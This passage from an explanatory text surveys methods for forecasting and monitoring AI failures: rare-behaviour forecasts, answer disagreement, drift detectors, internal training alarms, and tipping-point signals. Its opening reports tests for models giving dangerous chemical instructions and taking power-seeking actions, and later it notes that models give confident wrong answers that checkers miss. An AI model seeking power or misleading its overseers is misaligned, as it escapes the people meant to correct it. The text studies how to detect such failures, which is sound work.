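Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Their forecasts covered up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. In the tests of dangerous information, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a problem will appear as use grows, but too rough to show that a system narrowly meets a strict limit.

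The method assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, which may be false once people start trying to provoke the behaviour. It also assumes that the worst failures follow the same pattern as milder ones. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the bad answer. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of missing it. The testers in the example above would then forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the bad answer one time in 60, but a set that large would probably contain a query that produces it every time.

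### Disagreement between runs

A user with a single question needs a warning about that question. One way to get it is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers that have the same meaning and calculate

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, which suggests that the model is partly guessing.

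Repeated runs can reveal problems that don't show up in a single run. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a tester who ran them only once could have ranked them among the best.

But disagreement between runs can only expose errors that vary. If the contract reader misreads a clause in 30 percent of runs, three runs have a 63 percent chance of disagreeing. If it misreads a handwritten amendment the same way every time, the runs will always agree. Runs may also differ only in harmless rewording, which probably contributed to the early fall in agreement in Adeyemi and colleagues' prompt-compression tests.

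Comparing different models is of limited help in predicting the edge. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

### Distance from familiar data

A monitor can also check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new Telegram messages from the January messages used to train their original classifier. They scored the distance between the two sets as 0 if the new classifier did no better than guessing and 1 if it separated them perfectly. The distance rose from 0.20 in January to 0.75 in March, then fell to 0.57 in May. The original classifier's error kept rising, from 27.5 percent in March to 34.6 percent in May. Distance and error can move in opposite directions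 because some changes in the messages don't affect the task, while even a small change can greatly increase error.

Shakhovska and colleagues describe a monitor that combines this distance with the stability of the classifier's explanations and its uncertainty about new inputs. All three can be measured without knowing the correct answers. However, Shakhovska and colleagues label their published readings as average uncertainty alone. The table compares those readings with the true error over five periods (months for Telegram, years for Reddit). The Reddit classifier was trained on climate posts from 2019 to predict which posts would get the most upvotes.

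| Period | Reddit monitor | Reddit error | Telegram monitor | Telegram error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 15.3% | 0.212 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0.255 | 28.6% | 0.232 | 24.0% |
| 3 | 0.263 | 31.8% | 0.247 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 0.268 | 33.9% | 0.242 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 0.268 | 34.5% | 0.242 | 34.6% |

The rank correlation of 0.90 for Reddit means that the monitor put the five years in almost the right order. A random ordering would score at least 0.90 about one time in 24, and at least 0.60, the Telegram result, about one time in six. The error also rose in every period, so simply ordering the periods by date would have given a correlation of 1. To show that the monitor adds anything beyond the date, researchers would have to test it on data where the error sometimes falls.

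According to the paper, the monitor anticipates error up to six years ahead, but its readings cover only the four years after 2019, and each is compared with error from the same year. The monitor usefully warns of errors before anyone has checked the answers, but not before the errors occur.

Declining uncertain inputs did reduce errors. When the Reddit classifier classified only the half of the posts that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 32.4 percent to 23.4 percent. On Telegram, the same rule cut the error rate from 29.2 percent to 18.9 percent. But the Reddit classifier would have correctly classified 59 percent of the posts it declined. Both classifiers are very simple, so these results are weak evidence about language models that read contracts.

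### Measurements inside the model

Developers who have access to a model's internals can look for trouble there. For each token, a language model produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. RankMe measures how many of those dimensions the points really use. If $s_k$ is the share of the total spread along direction $k$, measured by singular values, then

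$$\text{RankMe} = e^{-\sum_k s_k \ln s_k}$$

RankMe is 100 when a model's representations spread equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest. Researchers who work on images usually take a fall in RankMe as a sign of damage, because a failing model tends to represent different inputs in the same few ways.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024 dimensions. Continued training on ordinary instructions gave a rank of about 813. Training repeatedly on the same eight examples made the model's loss on unfamiliar text 75 percent higher than in ordinary training, but the rank rose to 878. A monitor that treated a falling rank as a sign of damage would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. Setting the learning rate too high also damaged the model, and in that case the rank fell. Wang used a version of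 RankMe that first subtracts the average point. Without that step, the rank rose in two of the three runs with the high learning rate, so a small change in the calculation could determine whether the rank rises or falls.

Wang then built an alarm that combined five internal measures, including the rank, and responded to a change in either direction. Three runs each began with 300 steps of healthy training, then split into one healthy branch and three damaging ones. For each run, Wang set the alarm's thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two runs. The table shows how many steps after the split the alarm went off and when the loss on unfamiliar text crossed its own warning level.

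| Training after the split | Loss warning | Internal alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10 steps | 10 to 20 steps |
| Eight examples repeated | 20 to 30 steps | 20 to 30 steps |
| Switch to maths problems | 10 steps | 20 to 60 steps |
| Healthy | none | 60, 450 and 460 steps |

The internal alarm detected the damage in all nine cases but warned earlier than the loss in only one, by 10 steps. It also went off in all three healthy branches. The direction of the change helped distinguish repeated data from the other two problems, so the measures may be more useful for diagnosis than for warning. The experiment used one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

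### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have a warning sign, called critical slowing down, that resembles flutter damping more closely. A clear lake can absorb a little extra pollution and recover, but beyond some level it turns murky and stays that way. As the lake approaches this tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) set out the theory in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*.

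Let $x_t$ be how far the system is from its resting state at time $t$. Near that state, many systems roughly follow

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + \text{noise}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A disturbance shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ at each step. If the noise has variance $v$, then $x$ has variance

$$\frac{v}{1-\alpha^2}$$

At this kind of tipping point, $\alpha$ reaches 1. As it approaches 1, recovery slows, successive measurements become more alike, and their variance grows.

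| $\alpha$ | Steps to recover halfway | Variance, as a multiple of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

In an experiment reported in 2011, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake dominated by small fish, and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

This kind of prediction works only if the system has a state that carries over from one moment to the next and a tendency to return to it. The pressure must increase slowly compared with the speed of recovery, and the system must lose stability gradually. A large shock can push the system over the edge without warning. Observers also need many closely spaced measurements to estimate how $\alpha$ changes over time.

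A language model that answers separate requests doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing carries over between them. Its accuracy may collapse at some document length, but lengthening the documents doesn't push a single system slowly towards a tipping point. Conversations, long agent tasks and training runs do carry state forward, but no published work seems to demonstrate the full pattern of slower recovery and growing fluctuations before a failure in an AI system in use.

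The closest earlier results don't provide a warning sign that appears before performance drops. In Wang, Min and Zou's long-context test, scores became more variable during the drop, not before it. Dongre and colleagues measured how conversations return to a typical level, but they had only about seven changes per fit, too few to track whether recovery was slowing. In Wang's training experiment, the damaging conditions began all at once at the split, so there was no gradual approach to observe.

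Researchers could test this directly by inserting the same small mistake at different points in many long conversations and counting how many turns the model takes to recover. If recovery slowed steadily before behaviour collapsed, but not in conversations without a collapse, they would have something like a damping measurement.

### False alarms and silent failures

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of the contracts that the reader misreads and 5 percent of those it reads correctly. The reader misreads 3.75 percent of all contracts, so about 41 percent of the flags are correct. If it misread only one contract in a thousand, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct. Employees who check 50 correctly read contracts for every misread one may soon start ignoring the monitor.

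Watching several signals makes this worse, because each can raise a false alarm. Wang's alarm made ten checks, testing whether each of five measures had moved too far up or too far down. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm in a healthy run below 5 percent, Wang aimed for a 0.5 percent chance on each check. Showing that a single check meets this target takes about 600 healthy runs without a false alarm, but Wang had only two healthy runs for setting each threshold.

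Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. Some of these will be silent, meaning the system gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. The share of Telegram messages that the classifier got wrong with high confidence rose from 2 percent in January to 9 percent in May. In the 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues found that early language models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

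Shakhovska and colleagues also showed that corrupted data can mislead a confidence check. They predicted the popularity of Reddit posts with two classifiers, one for the text and one for information about the author and community. When they corrupted the text data, averaging the two gave an error of 45.0 percent, and giving more weight to the more confident classifier didn't help, because the text classifier remained confident. They reduced the error to 30.9 percent by giving less weight to the classifier whose data had changed most, but this method raised the error on undamaged data from 22.7 to 25.4 percent. It also made no difference when they corrupted the text from a Kyiv news channel, where the other classifier was weak.

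The separation theorem doesn't rule out detecting an unfamiliar feature once it appears during use, but a monitor will detect it only if the monitor measures something the feature changes.

### After an update

A map of the edge describes one version of a system, so developers can't assume that it still applies after they retrain the model. When Wang switched the training to maths problems, the model's loss on unseen maths problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, but its loss on general instructions worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer who tested only maths would have missed the decline on general instructions.

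A new version of a system can fail on different inputs even when its average score stays the same. Suppose the old version of a contract reader misread 30 of 1,000 test contracts, and the new one reads those correctly but misreads 30 others. The pass rate is still 97 percent, but the list of known failures no longer applies. Engineers can catch this by rerunning the same contracts, including ones the old version handled easily, and comparing the results one by one.

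Warning thresholds also go out of date as models change. In Wang's experiment, healthy runs that differed only in their random starting conditions settled at slightly different ranks, and the differences between runs were larger than the normal variation within a run. An alarm set for one version may therefore go off constantly on the next, or miss real damage.

Demand ratings last longer because they describe the questions, not the model. After an update, engineers can keep ADeLe's ratings and rerun the questions to get a new ability profile. Zhou and colleagues report that training a new assessor on the results takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the one based on a language model. Most of the work is in running and marking the questions again. Engineers who install new versions themselves know when to do this, but a company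 that rents a model over the internet needs to know when the supplier has changed it.
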